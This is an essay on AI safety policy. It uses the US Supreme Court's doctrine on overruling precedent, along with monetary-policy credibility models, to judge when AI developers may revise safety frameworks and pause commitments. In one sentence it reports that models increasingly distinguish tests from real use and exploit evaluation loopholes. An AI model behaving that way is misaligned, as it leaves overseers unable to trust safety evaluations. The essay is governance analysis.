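# When to revise an AI safety commitment: lessons from the law of overruling precedent

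## AI safety commitments and the law of overruling precedent

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer or a government to do something, or refrain from doing something, to limit the risks of AI. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in some cases, to stop work until protections were ready. These promises do not always last. A developer may revise one because the evidence about models or safeguards has changed, or because keeping it has become burdensome, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

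The US Supreme Court faces a version of this problem when litigants ask it to overrule one of its earlier decisions. A majority of the justices may think the decision was mistaken, but by their own account that is not reason enough to overrule it. The considerations they weigh, though not designed for technology companies, carry over fairly well because they separate whether a rule was bad from whether to abandon it now. People revising a promise tend to confuse these two questions.

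### Forms of safety commitment

The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

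These documents rely heavily on if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the capability threshold. Two examples come from the survey by Bengio and colleagues. Magic, a start-up, sets its thresholds as scores on capability benchmarks. If a model crosses one, the company must test it for dangerous capabilities and add security and deployment measures, or halt development. Naver, a South Korean internet company, sorts its systems by risk and promises not to deploy any that it rates high-risk.

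A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards are ready. *Silent Revision* (2026), an analysis of how developers' frameworks have changed, quotes one from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that if a model still in training matched or exceeded one that already required stronger protection against theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which sets out when the developer may stop following them. In another passage quoted in the analysis, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company's own belief about its rivals' progress therefore determines whether the promise still binds it.

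Developers have also made joint pledges. In July 2023 several agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 an international group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates all these kinds of voluntary commitments as failing on accountability. Companies revise them unilaterally, and no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal safety governance breaks down.

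Legislators have begun to make parts of these commitments legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governments also change course, as the United States did when Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements.

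### Why bind oneself, and why keep room to change

Writing down safeguards before building a dangerous model is a way for a developer to resist later pressure to weaken them. At that stage, it can decide what it wants without knowing exactly what the safeguards will cost. Once the model is finished and a competitor is about to release, the same people may judge differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the pressure they will face: rivals can undercut a laboratory that spends on safety, and when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

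A commitment also lets other people plan. A legislator weighing a new law, or an engineer choosing an employer, can take a developer's promise into account, but only as far as they expect the developer to keep it. A promise may also encourage rivals to follow. If a company holds back on safeguards partly because it fears that competitors won't spend on them, a credible public commitment by one competitor reduces that fear, though this effect is hard to measure.

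The case for flexibility is that developers make safety commitments while evidence about the risks is still limited. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. A safety framework is early action almost by definition. The same review reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a commitment that relies on a pre-deployment test may come to depend on one that no longer measures what its designers thought it did.

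A commitment does little to bind a developer that can drop it at will, but one that nobody can alter may lock in an error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had made their commitments vaguer or weaker between versions without clear justification. It acknowledged that some of these changes may reflect learning, but without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can hardly tell a correction from a retreat. AI safety commitments lack a standard for revision that falls between full discretion and a ban on changes.

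### Stare decisis

A precedent is an earlier court decision that guides later cases on the same question. Stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided", is a court's practice of following its earlier decisions unless it has a special reason not to. A court overrules one of its precedents when it decides that the precedent is no longer law. Lower courts cannot overrule the courts above them, so the interesting case is a supreme court reconsidering its own decisions.

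Stare decisis, the practice of following precedent, only matters when judges disagree with the precedent, because it means keeping some decisions they would not make today. When a court follows an old decision because it thinks the decision is right, it is merely reaffirming it, as Murrill (2018) points out in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, a report for the US Congress.

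Murrill collects the usual reasons for following precedent. People can predict how a court will rule, so they can settle disputes without going to court. Judges also do not have to reconsider everything; Benjamin Cardozo, later a justice, thought in 1921 that reopening every past decision in every case would push their labour almost to the breaking point. Alexander Hamilton wanted precedents to bind judges so that they would not have arbitrary discretion, and Justice Lewis Powell warned that without stare decisis the Constitution would be "nothing more than what five Justices say it is". Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle the rule than to settle it correctly.

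Two of the reasons for following precedent, that it restrains an institution's later decisions and that it lets others plan, also appear in the preambles of AI safety frameworks. AI developers also hope their commitments will lead rivals to make similar ones. This reason has no counterpart in the law of precedent, because the Supreme Court has no competitors.

Keeping rules settled lets errors survive, so the Court has tried to balance stability against correction by requiring a special justification for overruling, meaning a reason beyond the belief that the earlier decision was wrong. The Court used the phrase in *Arizona v. Rumsey* (1984), and in *Janus* (2018), a case about union fees, it asked for "strong grounds". The requirement is weaker in constitutional cases than in cases about ordinary statutes, because Congress can amend a statute that the Court has misread, but only a constitutional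 amendment can correct a constitutional ruling from outside the Court. Amendments have displaced only five Supreme Court precedents in the country's history. Some judges reject the balance altogether. Justice William O. Douglas argued in 1949 that a judge swears to uphold the Constitution, not his predecessors' interpretation of it.

### The factors a court weighs

In *Janus* the Court listed five considerations, and Murrill illustrates each from the case law.

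Quality of reasoning is the first factor in the list, though poor reasoning alone does not appear to be enough to justify overruling a precedent. In 1943 the Court held that states could not compel schoolchildren to salute the flag, and it refuted point by point a decision only three years old. Consistency is how well the precedent fits with the Court's other decisions. Later cases may have undermined its legal basis, or it may be a recent outlier from an older line of cases. The justices sometimes disagree about which line is the outlier.

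A rule is workable if the people who must apply it can do so consistently. In 1976 the Court shielded state governments from federal wage rules when they performed "traditional" government functions. It never explained how to tell which functions were traditional, so lower courts struggled to apply the test, and the Court abandoned it nine years later.

Changed facts are changes in the world, or in what people know about it, that remove the factual basis of a rule. When the Court ended school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it cited psychological evidence about the stigma of separation that contradicted the assumptions of its 1896 ruling. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the change was in how people shopped. Earlier decisions had stopped states from making retailers with no physical presence there collect sales tax. After shopping moved online, the states were losing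 up to $33 billion a year by one estimate.

Unlike the other factors, reliance weighs in favor of keeping a precedent, and it can justify keeping even a flawed one. A reliance interest is what people stand to lose because they arranged their affairs around a rule that the court then changes. The Court has given reliance the most weight in property and contract cases, but can also find reasons to discount it. In *Janus*, unions and public employers had negotiated contracts on the assumption that non-members would pay fees. The Court answered that free speech mattered more, that the contracts would expire within a few years, that the old test was too unclear to rely on, and that its own recent criticism of the precedent had put everyone on notice. An AI developer could give all but the first of these reasons to explain why nobody should have relied on its safety framework.

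Nobody can say with confidence how much each factor weighs. Murrill found it difficult to predict when the Court will overrule, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of factors or a set of weights. *The Thrust and Parry of Stare Decisis in the Roberts Court*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, pairs each common argument for overruling with an equally available reply. For example, a judge can call an old precedent outdated or say it has stood the test of time, and can fault a loose rule for inviting arbitrary results or defend it for allowing fine distinctions. The note concludes that stare decisis is a "malleable rhetorical tool", at least in cases where the precedent's reach or correctness is open to dispute. Decision-makers who borrow the factors can therefore use them to identify what to look into, but not to produce the answer.

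### The factors at work: Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the factors to a 91-year-old precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in 1914. It gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, without citing any of these causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. A unanimous Court ruled against the president, reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and not part of the executive power.

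In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired two commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, again without alleging any cause listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. In most of the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts argues from the Constitution's text and history that the president must be able to remove such officials at will. He discusses stare decisis in about four pages, covering four factors that he wrote all favoured overruling the precedent.

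On quality of reasoning, the majority found that the 1935 Court had reached its result only by attaching the prefix "quasi" to the work of investigating and prosecuting companies, which remained executive. On consistency, it found that the Court had applied the precedent only once, in 1958, and had since undermined its premises, refusing in 2010 and 2020 to extend it to new kinds of agency. The majority said that keeping the precedent would mean departing from almost every later case on the subject.

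On workability, Roberts listed five competing accounts of what the precedent protected, ranging from every agency with several members to only those that closely resemble the FTC of 1935. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the precedent had worked well. She said Congress had built agencies on the rule for decades with little difficulty, and the Court had seldom needed to revisit it because few disputes arose. She blamed the recent confusion in the lower courts on the Supreme Court's own emergency orders, which had already begun to abandon the precedent. She also asked whether the new rule would be easier to apply. The majority had left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and had put off the question of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. The dissent's complaint about the emergency orders exposes a weakness in two of the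 factors, because a court can unsettle its own precedent and then cite the unsettled law as a reason to overrule it.

The sharpest disagreement was over reliance. The majority accepted that Congress may well have relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, but held that this reliance was not "legitimate" because Congress had used the precedent to take power that belonged to the president. In the majority's view, the public's most important interest was in a government it could hold to account through the president.

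Sotomayor's dissent answered with specific examples of reliance on the 1935 decision. Within weeks of the ruling, the House of Representatives amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to write the ruling into it. Congress reaffirmed the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same year, after witnesses had assured it that the decision gave ample legal ground. Dozens of agencies followed. She argued that independence was essential to them, since nobody had proposed setting up the FTC without it. Businesses and ordinary citizens had also organised their affairs on the understanding that some decisions would not depend on political favour. Dismissing this reliance because the precedent was wrong, she wrote, "gets stare decisis backwards", since the practice exists to protect people who relied on decisions that a later majority thinks mistaken.

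Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, conceded part of the point. He acknowledged that Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, and very possibly would not have done so if it had known the president would come to control them. Congress cannot easily take the powers back. A simple majority granted them, but the president can veto a bill to withdraw them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

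Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, concluded that the Court gave stare decisis little if any weight. That is slightly too strong, since the majority did go through the factors and its points about consistency do not depend on its reading of the Constitution. But the criticism is right about reliance. If reliance counts only when the old rule was right, it protects nobody in the cases for which stare decisis exists. A narrower and better version of the majority's argument is that a party who gained from an error at someone else's expense has a weak claim to keep the gain. That would roughly describe a competitor that had counted on a rival's pause to catch up, but not a government that had put off legislation because the rival had promised to pause.

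None of the majority's four factors concerned changed facts. The FTC has acquired many more powers since 1935, but the majority held that the agency was exercising executive power even then, so the precedent had been wrong from the start. Changed facts are likely to matter more for AI commitments, because what models can do changes within months.

### Turning the factors into questions

Judges rule on disputes between other parties, and the losing side's argument is published alongside their own. A developer revising its own promise, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026, is both the maker of the promise and the judge of whether to keep it. US agencies that reverse a policy are in a similar position, so the change-in-position doctrine requires them to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. For the same reason, the questions below require answers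 that someone other than the reviser can check.

| Factor | What a court asks | What to ask about a safety commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of reasoning | Was the earlier decision badly reasoned? | What mistake did the commitment rest on, apart from its maker now wishing it had promised less? |
| Consistency | Do the court's other decisions leave this one an outlier? | Does the commitment conflict with the maker's other pledges or legal duties, and did the maker create the conflict? |
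| Workability | Can lower courts apply the rule consistently? | Can the people who must carry it out tell what it requires, and would the replacement be clearer? |
| Changed facts | Has the rule lost its factual basis? | Which fact behind the commitment has changed, and what evidence can outsiders inspect? |
| Reliance | Who would suffer hardship if the rule went? | Who arranged their affairs around the commitment, and can they still undo what they did? |

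## Establish what was promised and how strong a reason is needed to change it

People who argue about whether a developer was right to drop a promise often disagree about what the promise was. One side remembers a ban and the other a statement of intent, as in the dispute over whether the RSP bound Anthropic to pause. Anyone making or judging a revision should settle what the old text meant before asking how good a reason it takes to change it.

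### Reading a commitment

A reader needs to know who is bound by a commitment, what they must do, what triggers it and how firm it is. One sentence in Amazon's framework covers all four. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records, the team that tests Amazon's models for critical capabilities "will report to Amazon senior leadership" any result above the threshold. Amazon also lists the recipients: the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. If the team found such a result and didn't report it to them, Amazon would plainly have broken its commitment. The sentence only requires the team to report the result, so Amazon could keep this commitment and still continue work on the model.

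Most commitments are harder to pin down. Some, like Anthropic's clause about its lead over rivals, depend on the company's own judgement. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic gave the equivalent decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP.

Other commitments do not fully specify the required action. OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest capability threshold but does not say whether it would withdraw models it has already released.

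The commitments differ most in their triggers. Meta's applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not set it off. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is more definite, because it applies when AI brings about a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders would know what to look for, though they could disagree about the measurement.

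A reader should also look for escape clauses. The version of the RSP in force in 2025 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. If it had lowered its safeguards under this clause and done both, it would have kept its commitment.

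### From "must" to "may"

The verb usually shows how firm a commitment is. The examples below come from the same assessment.

| Wording | What the developer gives up | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Must" | Any choice, once the trigger is met | Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that a model released under its ASL-3 safeguards is within the accepted range of risk |
| "Will" | The freedom to act otherwise without breaking its word | Amazon's testing team will report results above the threshold |
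| "Aim to" | The freedom not to try | Google DeepMind aims to tell government authorities about models that pose a material risk to public safety |
| "May" | Nothing | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

"Must" is only slightly stronger than "will" in a document that the company can rewrite, but "will" is much stronger than "aim to", because a company can fail to do something and still have aimed to do it. A one-word edit can weaken a commitment by several steps, as when xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025. The rest of the sentence matters too, because a company that says it "will take appropriate measures" has promised very little, even though "will" is a firm verb.

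SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". Anthropic's framework, in the version before its February 2026 revision, scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could find much firmer wording in one another's documents. One criterion was a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on it, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

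These scores measure wording, against a standard that SaferAI set above current practice. A company may be more careful in private than its documents require, or it may ignore them. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety tests. Companies may also write firmer commitments when they expect less pressure to carry them out, which could explain why the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria went to a company outside the five leading developers. The scores are most useful for finding where a framework leaves the company a choice.

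AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that developers explain their plans publicly but distinguish them from binding commitments. It adds that developers who are uncertain about the risks can still make firm promises that are conditional on warning signs. If a safety measure would be burdensome and ineffective for one company acting alone, the company can promise to adopt it if all the other leading developers do, and explain what assurance it would accept.

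Few frameworks come with such labels. A fair default is to read an unlabelled sentence as a reasonable outsider would have read it on the day of publication, given how the company's executives described it then. Contract lawyers similarly tend to resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text. Without this default, a developer could get credit for a firm promise and later claim that the promise was vague.

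### Why courts protect some precedents more than others

How strong a reason the U.S. Supreme Court demands for overruling a precedent depends partly on who else could correct the mistake. One example is *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble held a patent on a Spider-Man toy that shot foam string from the palm of the hand. To settle a lawsuit, Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew of *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), in which the Court had barred royalties for the use of an invention after its patent expires. When Marvel learned of the decision, it asked a court to confirm that it could stop paying when the patent expired in 2010, and Kimble eventually asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*.

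Kimble had the stronger economic argument. Spreading royalties over a longer period usually lowers the rate, which can help competition. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, saw no error in this analysis but kept the precedent. *Brulotte* interpreted a statute, so its critics could ask Congress to change the rule. Congress had amended the patent laws several times without changing it, and had declined to pass bills that would have replaced it. The rule was also easy to apply, while Kimble's alternative would have required a costly economic inquiry in each case. Kimble could not point to any new study or theory since 1964. On his account, the earlier Court had the knowledge it needed and decided wrongly. Because the precedent also concerned property and contracts, where reliance matters most, Kagan wrote that overruling it would take a "superspecial justification".

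According to Murrill, the Court did not adopt its weaker protection for constitutional precedents, which Congress cannot correct by statute, until the twentieth century. Kagan also described a kind of statute whose precedents are easier to overrule. Congress wrote the main antitrust law, for example, in broad terms and left the courts to develop its meaning, so the Court revises its antitrust precedents relatively freely as economic understanding improves.

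Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, wanted to treat *Brulotte* the same way. He argued that judges had made up the rule from an economic theory, so judges should correct it. He thought Congress's failure to act proved little, since passing any law is hard.

### Policies that their authors can amend

A safety framework looks more like one of the Court's antitrust precedents than like *Brulotte*. The developer wrote it about a subject where knowledge is still growing. Only the developer can correct it, though a legislature can impose additional rules. By Alito's reasoning, a developer that finds a mistake should fix it without needing an extraordinary reason.

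The Supreme Court reconsiders constitutional precedents more readily than other precedents because its errors could otherwise last for generations. But a company board that keeps a mistaken promise today can drop it next month, so the mistake usually causes only a month's delay. Dropping a sound promise can do damage that lasts much longer. If a developer relaxes its security and someone steals a model, restoring the old policy will not undo the theft.

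So for company policies, it matters how long each kind of mistake would last, as well as who could correct it. A developer needs little justification to strengthen a commitment, or to weaken one that it could easily restore, such as a promise to publish a report every quarter. It needs a strong justification to weaken a commitment that guards against permanent harm. The wording also matters. Changing "will" to "may" withdraws a promise, but deleting a statement that the company "may" do something does not, because no one was entitled to expect it.

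### A decision rule

These considerations fit into a simple rule: revise a commitment when the expected gain exceeds the losses of those who relied on it plus the loss of credibility. Let *p* be the probability that the argument for revision is correct, *B* the benefit of revising if it is, and *D* the damage if it is not. Let *R* be the losses of those who relied on the commitment and *K* the loss of credibility. The rule is then to revise if

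*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *D* > *R* + *K*

Suppose a developer has promised to have an outside laboratory test each new model for six weeks before release. The developer now believes the test detects nothing useful and wants to drop it. The numbers in this example are invented. Dollar amounts are in millions and cover the effects on everyone, including the public.

| Quantity | Invented value |
| --- | --- |
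| *B*: benefit of earlier releases, if the test is useless | 60 |
| *D*: damage from dangers the test would have caught, if it works | 100 |
| *R*: losses of the laboratory, which hired staff for the work, and of customers who planned around its results | 10 |
| *K*: loss of credibility, as people discount the developer's other promises | 20 |

If nobody had relied on the promise and credibility did not matter, the developer should drop the test once it was more than 62.5% sure that the test was useless, because at 62.5% the expected benefit (0.625 × 60) equals the expected damage (0.375 × 100). Adding the 30 for reliance and credibility raises the threshold to about 81%. A developer that is 70% sure should therefore keep its promise, even though it would not make that promise today. In this example, the special justification that courts ask for corresponds to the extra confidence needed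 to get from 62.5% to 81%.

The result changes if the developer counts only its own stakes. Suppose it would receive 50 of the 60 in benefits but bear only 20 of the 100 in damage. It ignores the losses of the laboratory and the customers, and it bears only 15 of the loss of credibility, because the rest of that loss falls on other developers whose promises people also come to doubt. Its bar then drops to 50%, so it could apply the formula sincerely and still abandon the test on even odds.

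Nobody will know these quantities precisely, and reliance may be especially hard to estimate. In *Kimble* the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that it did not know whether anyone had drafted contracts in reliance on the old rule, but it treated the reasonable possibility that someone had as a further reason to keep the rule. Alito objected that Marvel had offered no evidence of such reliance. The formula allows a position between theirs by weighting a possible loss by its probability, so that a 20% chance of a loss of 50 counts as a loss of 10. It can also show which disagreements affect the decision. If doubling *K* doesn't change the decision, there is no need to settle an argument about reputation.

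The formula leaves out the option of waiting. A developer that is 80% sure could keep the promise for one more release and run its preferred test alongside the old one. If the comparison is likely to move its estimate well above or below the bar, the delay may be worthwhile.

### What breaking a promise should cost

The example used a fixed number for the loss of credibility. But a developer's critics, customers and regulators can make that loss larger or smaller by how they respond to a revision, so they have to consider how large it should be.

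Economists have studied this problem in monetary policy. A government wants people to expect low inflation. Once workers and employers have signed wage contracts based on that expectation, the government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and employers foresee this and write higher inflation into their contracts, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A developer with a finished model is similarly tempted to break its promise, and outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less.

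Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) builds on her 1992 model of this problem. In the model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can still override the banker if it accepts a fixed loss. In ordinary times, the government would gain less than this loss by overriding, so the banker can keep to a low-inflation policy. In an extreme shock, it would gain more, so the banker gives way just enough that overriding is no longer worthwhile. The policy therefore bends only in emergencies, and the government never has to override the banker.

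If there is no penalty for overriding the banker, the banker has no independence and the promise of low inflation is empty. If the penalty is unlimited, the banker can stick to the rule through a war or a banking crisis. The best penalty is in between, which Lohmann describes as "just low enough" to be worth accepting sometimes and "just high enough" not to be worth accepting always.

The model is also a reason to be cautious about developers that have never revised a commitment. The banker gives way before anyone overrides the rule, so a record without overrides does not prove that the policy stayed the same. A company's safety officer could similarly read a capability threshold generously when a release depends on it, without changing the framework's text.

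A fixed penalty for breaking a promise deters a developer when the gain from breaking it is small but not when the gain is large, whatever the developer's reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking a promise would gain a developer 40 when a rival is about to release a better model, and 80 when the promised safeguard has turned out to be useless. Any penalty between 40 and 80 stops the developer from breaking the promise to compete but lets it drop the useless safeguard. But if the rival's release raises the gain from 40 to 90, no fixed penalty works, because one high enough to make the developer resist competition also prevents it from correcting its mistake.

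Lohmann's later work suggests solving this by making the penalty for breaking a promise depend on the reason. The penalty comes from an audience that notices the breach, and some audiences can tell a good excuse from a bad one. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target, but it explained why to a small group of specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. A French government that had tied the franc to the German mark might also have had good reasons to break the link after German unification, but Lohmann thought most voters were unlikely to follow the explanation and would have punished the government anyway.

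AI developers also answer to more than one audience. Researchers who study safety frameworks can tell a sound revision from a convenient one, but, as Lohmann warns of expert audiences generally, there may be too few of them to penalize a developer much. Customers and voters could penalize it heavily, but few of them are likely to read a framework closely. The best available arrangement is probably for the researchers to judge the reasons for a revision and for legislators, large customers and journalists to rely on their judgment.

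Penalizing revisions too heavily also affects which promises developers make. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identified the consequences of breaking a commitment as a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones. Critics who condemn every revision equally may therefore encourage developers to write "may" instead of "will". California's SB 53 could have the same effect, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and it leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

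### Objections to the analogy

A developer judges its own case and, unlike a court, can profit from the ruling, because dropping a promise may let it release a model months earlier and keep the revenue. Many developers also lack people whose job is to challenge management's decisions. SaferAI gave seven of the 12 companies 10% or less on this measure, and seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions, and Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, about changes to the RSP.

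This is a good argument for a heavier burden on developers than on courts. A developer could fairly reply that it knows the technology better than any outsider, and that too high a bar would bind it to promises that do no good. Those points bear on who should supply the evidence and how high the bar should be, but they don't show that the developer should judge the evidence alone. In the laboratory test example, the bar can stay at 81% if someone with no stake in the release estimates the probability. If the developer estimates it, the bar should be higher to allow for wishful thinking.

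Another objection is that stare decisis does not constrain even judges. Paulsen (2008), in *Does the Supreme Court's Current Doctrine of Stare Decisis Require Adherence*, applied the Court's factors to the doctrine itself and concluded that it fails its own tests. He also found, as the *Harvard Law Review* note did, that the same factor can support either side. In 1992 the Court reaffirmed the core of its main abortion precedent partly because overruling it "under fire" would damage the Court's legitimacy. In 2003 it overruled a precedent that had allowed states to ban gay sex, partly because of the "substantial and continuing" criticism of that precedent.

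*Kimble* is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Six justices, including the conservative Antonin Scalia and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg, accepted the economic criticism of a precedent and still refused to overrule it. But *Kimble* concerned a statute, and Paulsen was writing mainly about constitutional cases, in which only the Court can readily correct its mistakes. Developers are likewise the only ones who can readily correct their own commitments, so his criticism applies to them with some force. A developer can reduce the problem by committing to how it will weigh the factors before it knows which answer it wants. For example, when it makes a promise, it could state what evidence would justify dropping it and who will assess that evidence.

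Paulsen also thinks it unreasonable to rely on precedent at all. He compares people who do so to Charlie Brown, who keeps trusting Lucy to hold the football and keeps falling over. If this argument applied to AI commitments, a developer with a record of broken promises would need less of a reason to break the next one, because nobody should have believed it. Measuring reliance by what the developer invited people to expect avoids this result. A company that used a promise to recruit staff or to argue against regulation cannot later say that it was unreasonable to believe the promise.

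Some defenders of voluntary frameworks reject the comparison with precedent. They regard a framework as a disclosure of how a company currently thinks about risk, which the company should update whenever its thinking changes. This view often describes frameworks accurately. SaferAI also concluded that current frameworks serve internal learning better than outside accountability, and flexible wording can be appropriate for a company still working out its methods.

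But reading a framework as disclosure does not explain a sentence such as "we will pause training", in which the company says what it will do. A company that wants its framework to be read as disclosure can label it that way and give up the credit that comes with a promise. It would still need a reason to change the document at the last minute. Publishing a plan is useful because other people can examine it and object before the company acts, and they lose that chance if the company rewrites the plan just before it applies.

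## Test whether the facts have changed

Developers who revise a safety commitment usually say that circumstances have changed. This is nearly always true, but it supports the revision only if the change affects a fact the commitment was based on. Courts have long experience distinguishing such changes from irrelevant ones.

### What courts accept as changed facts

In 1992 three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the Court may overrule a precedent if facts have changed so much, or people have come to see them so differently, as to have "robbed the old rule of significant application or justification". Murrill recounts their two examples, the school segregation ruling of 1954 and *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Before *Parrish*, the Court had struck down minimum-wage laws because they interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to agree on terms. In *Parrish*, decided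 during the Great Depression, it upheld one, citing economic conditions, workers' weak bargaining position and the cost to taxpayers of supporting people who did not earn a living wage.

In the wage case the economy had changed, while in the segregation case the judges came to better understand a harm that had always existed. Both can reasonably count, but the phrase about seeing facts differently is loose, because judges and companies can use it to describe a simple change of mind as a new view of the facts.

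Statistics played a larger part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018). The rule that exempted retailers with no physical presence in a state, such as a shop or a warehouse, dated from 1967, and the Court had reaffirmed it in 1992. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to keep the rule in 1992 out of respect for precedent alone. Twenty-six years later he wrote the opinion, for a majority of five, that overruled it. These are some of his figures:

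| | 1992 | 2017 or 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans with internet access | Less than 2% | About 89% |
| Sales by remote sellers | $180 billion (mail order) | More than $500 billion |
| States' estimated yearly loss of tax | $694 million to $3 billion | $8 billion to $33 billion |

The sales figures overstate the change because they aren't adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about three-quarters over the period, so remote sales grew by perhaps 60% in real terms. Kennedy had better evidence that the rule no longer served its purpose. The 1992 Court wanted to spare distant sellers the burden of dealing with thousands of tax authorities, and it used physical presence to decide whom to spare. By 2018 physical presence was a poor guide to that burden. A firm with one salesperson in every state had to collect tax everywhere, while a firm with 500 salespeople in one place and a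 national website did not. Kennedy also thought the rule had been wrong from the start and that the internet had made it more harmful.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with three colleagues, agreed that the 1967 decision was a mistake. But he thought the growth of online shopping was a reason to leave the rule alone, because an important industry had developed around it. He wanted Congress to decide. It had three bills on the subject pending and could weigh the cost to small sellers, who would face more than 10,000 tax jurisdictions with different rules. Illinois, for example, taxed a Snickers bar as candy and a Twix as food, because a Twix contains flour. Roberts also disputed the urgency, writing that the harm was "apparently receding with time". States were already collecting about 80% of the revenue they could expect without the rule, and Amazon had begun collecting the tax voluntarily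 in every state that had one.

Both sides relied on the same report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office estimated that states were losing $8 billion to $13 billion a year. The higher figures came from South Dakota's brief. Anyone judging an AI developer's revision should likewise check whether the key estimate comes from the party that wants the change, and whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

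Roberts's argument about Congress applies only partly here, because a legislature cannot amend a company's policy on its behalf. But some changes affect every developer at once, and a law or joint agreement may be a better response to those than a revision by one company.

### The Canadian test

The Supreme Court of Canada has a stricter test for trial judges, who must normally follow the rulings of higher courts. In *Bedford* (2013), a challenge to the country's prostitution laws, it held that a trial judge may revisit a higher court's ruling if new legal issues arise, or if a change in the circumstances or evidence "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate". The precedent at issue was a 1990 advisory opinion in which the Court had upheld two of the three challenged provisions, as the American Judges Association's *The Role of Stare Decisis Considered by the Supreme Court of Canada*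 (2013) explains.

*Carter* (2015) best illustrates how the test works. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada had upheld the criminal ban on assisting a suicide. Sue Rodriguez, who brought that case, was dying of ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and wanted a doctor's help to die when her suffering became intolerable. Two decades later Gloria Taylor, who had the same disease, made the same request. Because their situations were so similar, the Court examined the beliefs behind the 1993 ruling. The earlier judges had thought that people widely accepted a moral distinction between passive and active euthanasia, that only a total ban could protect vulnerable patients, and that Western countries largely agreed such a ban was needed.

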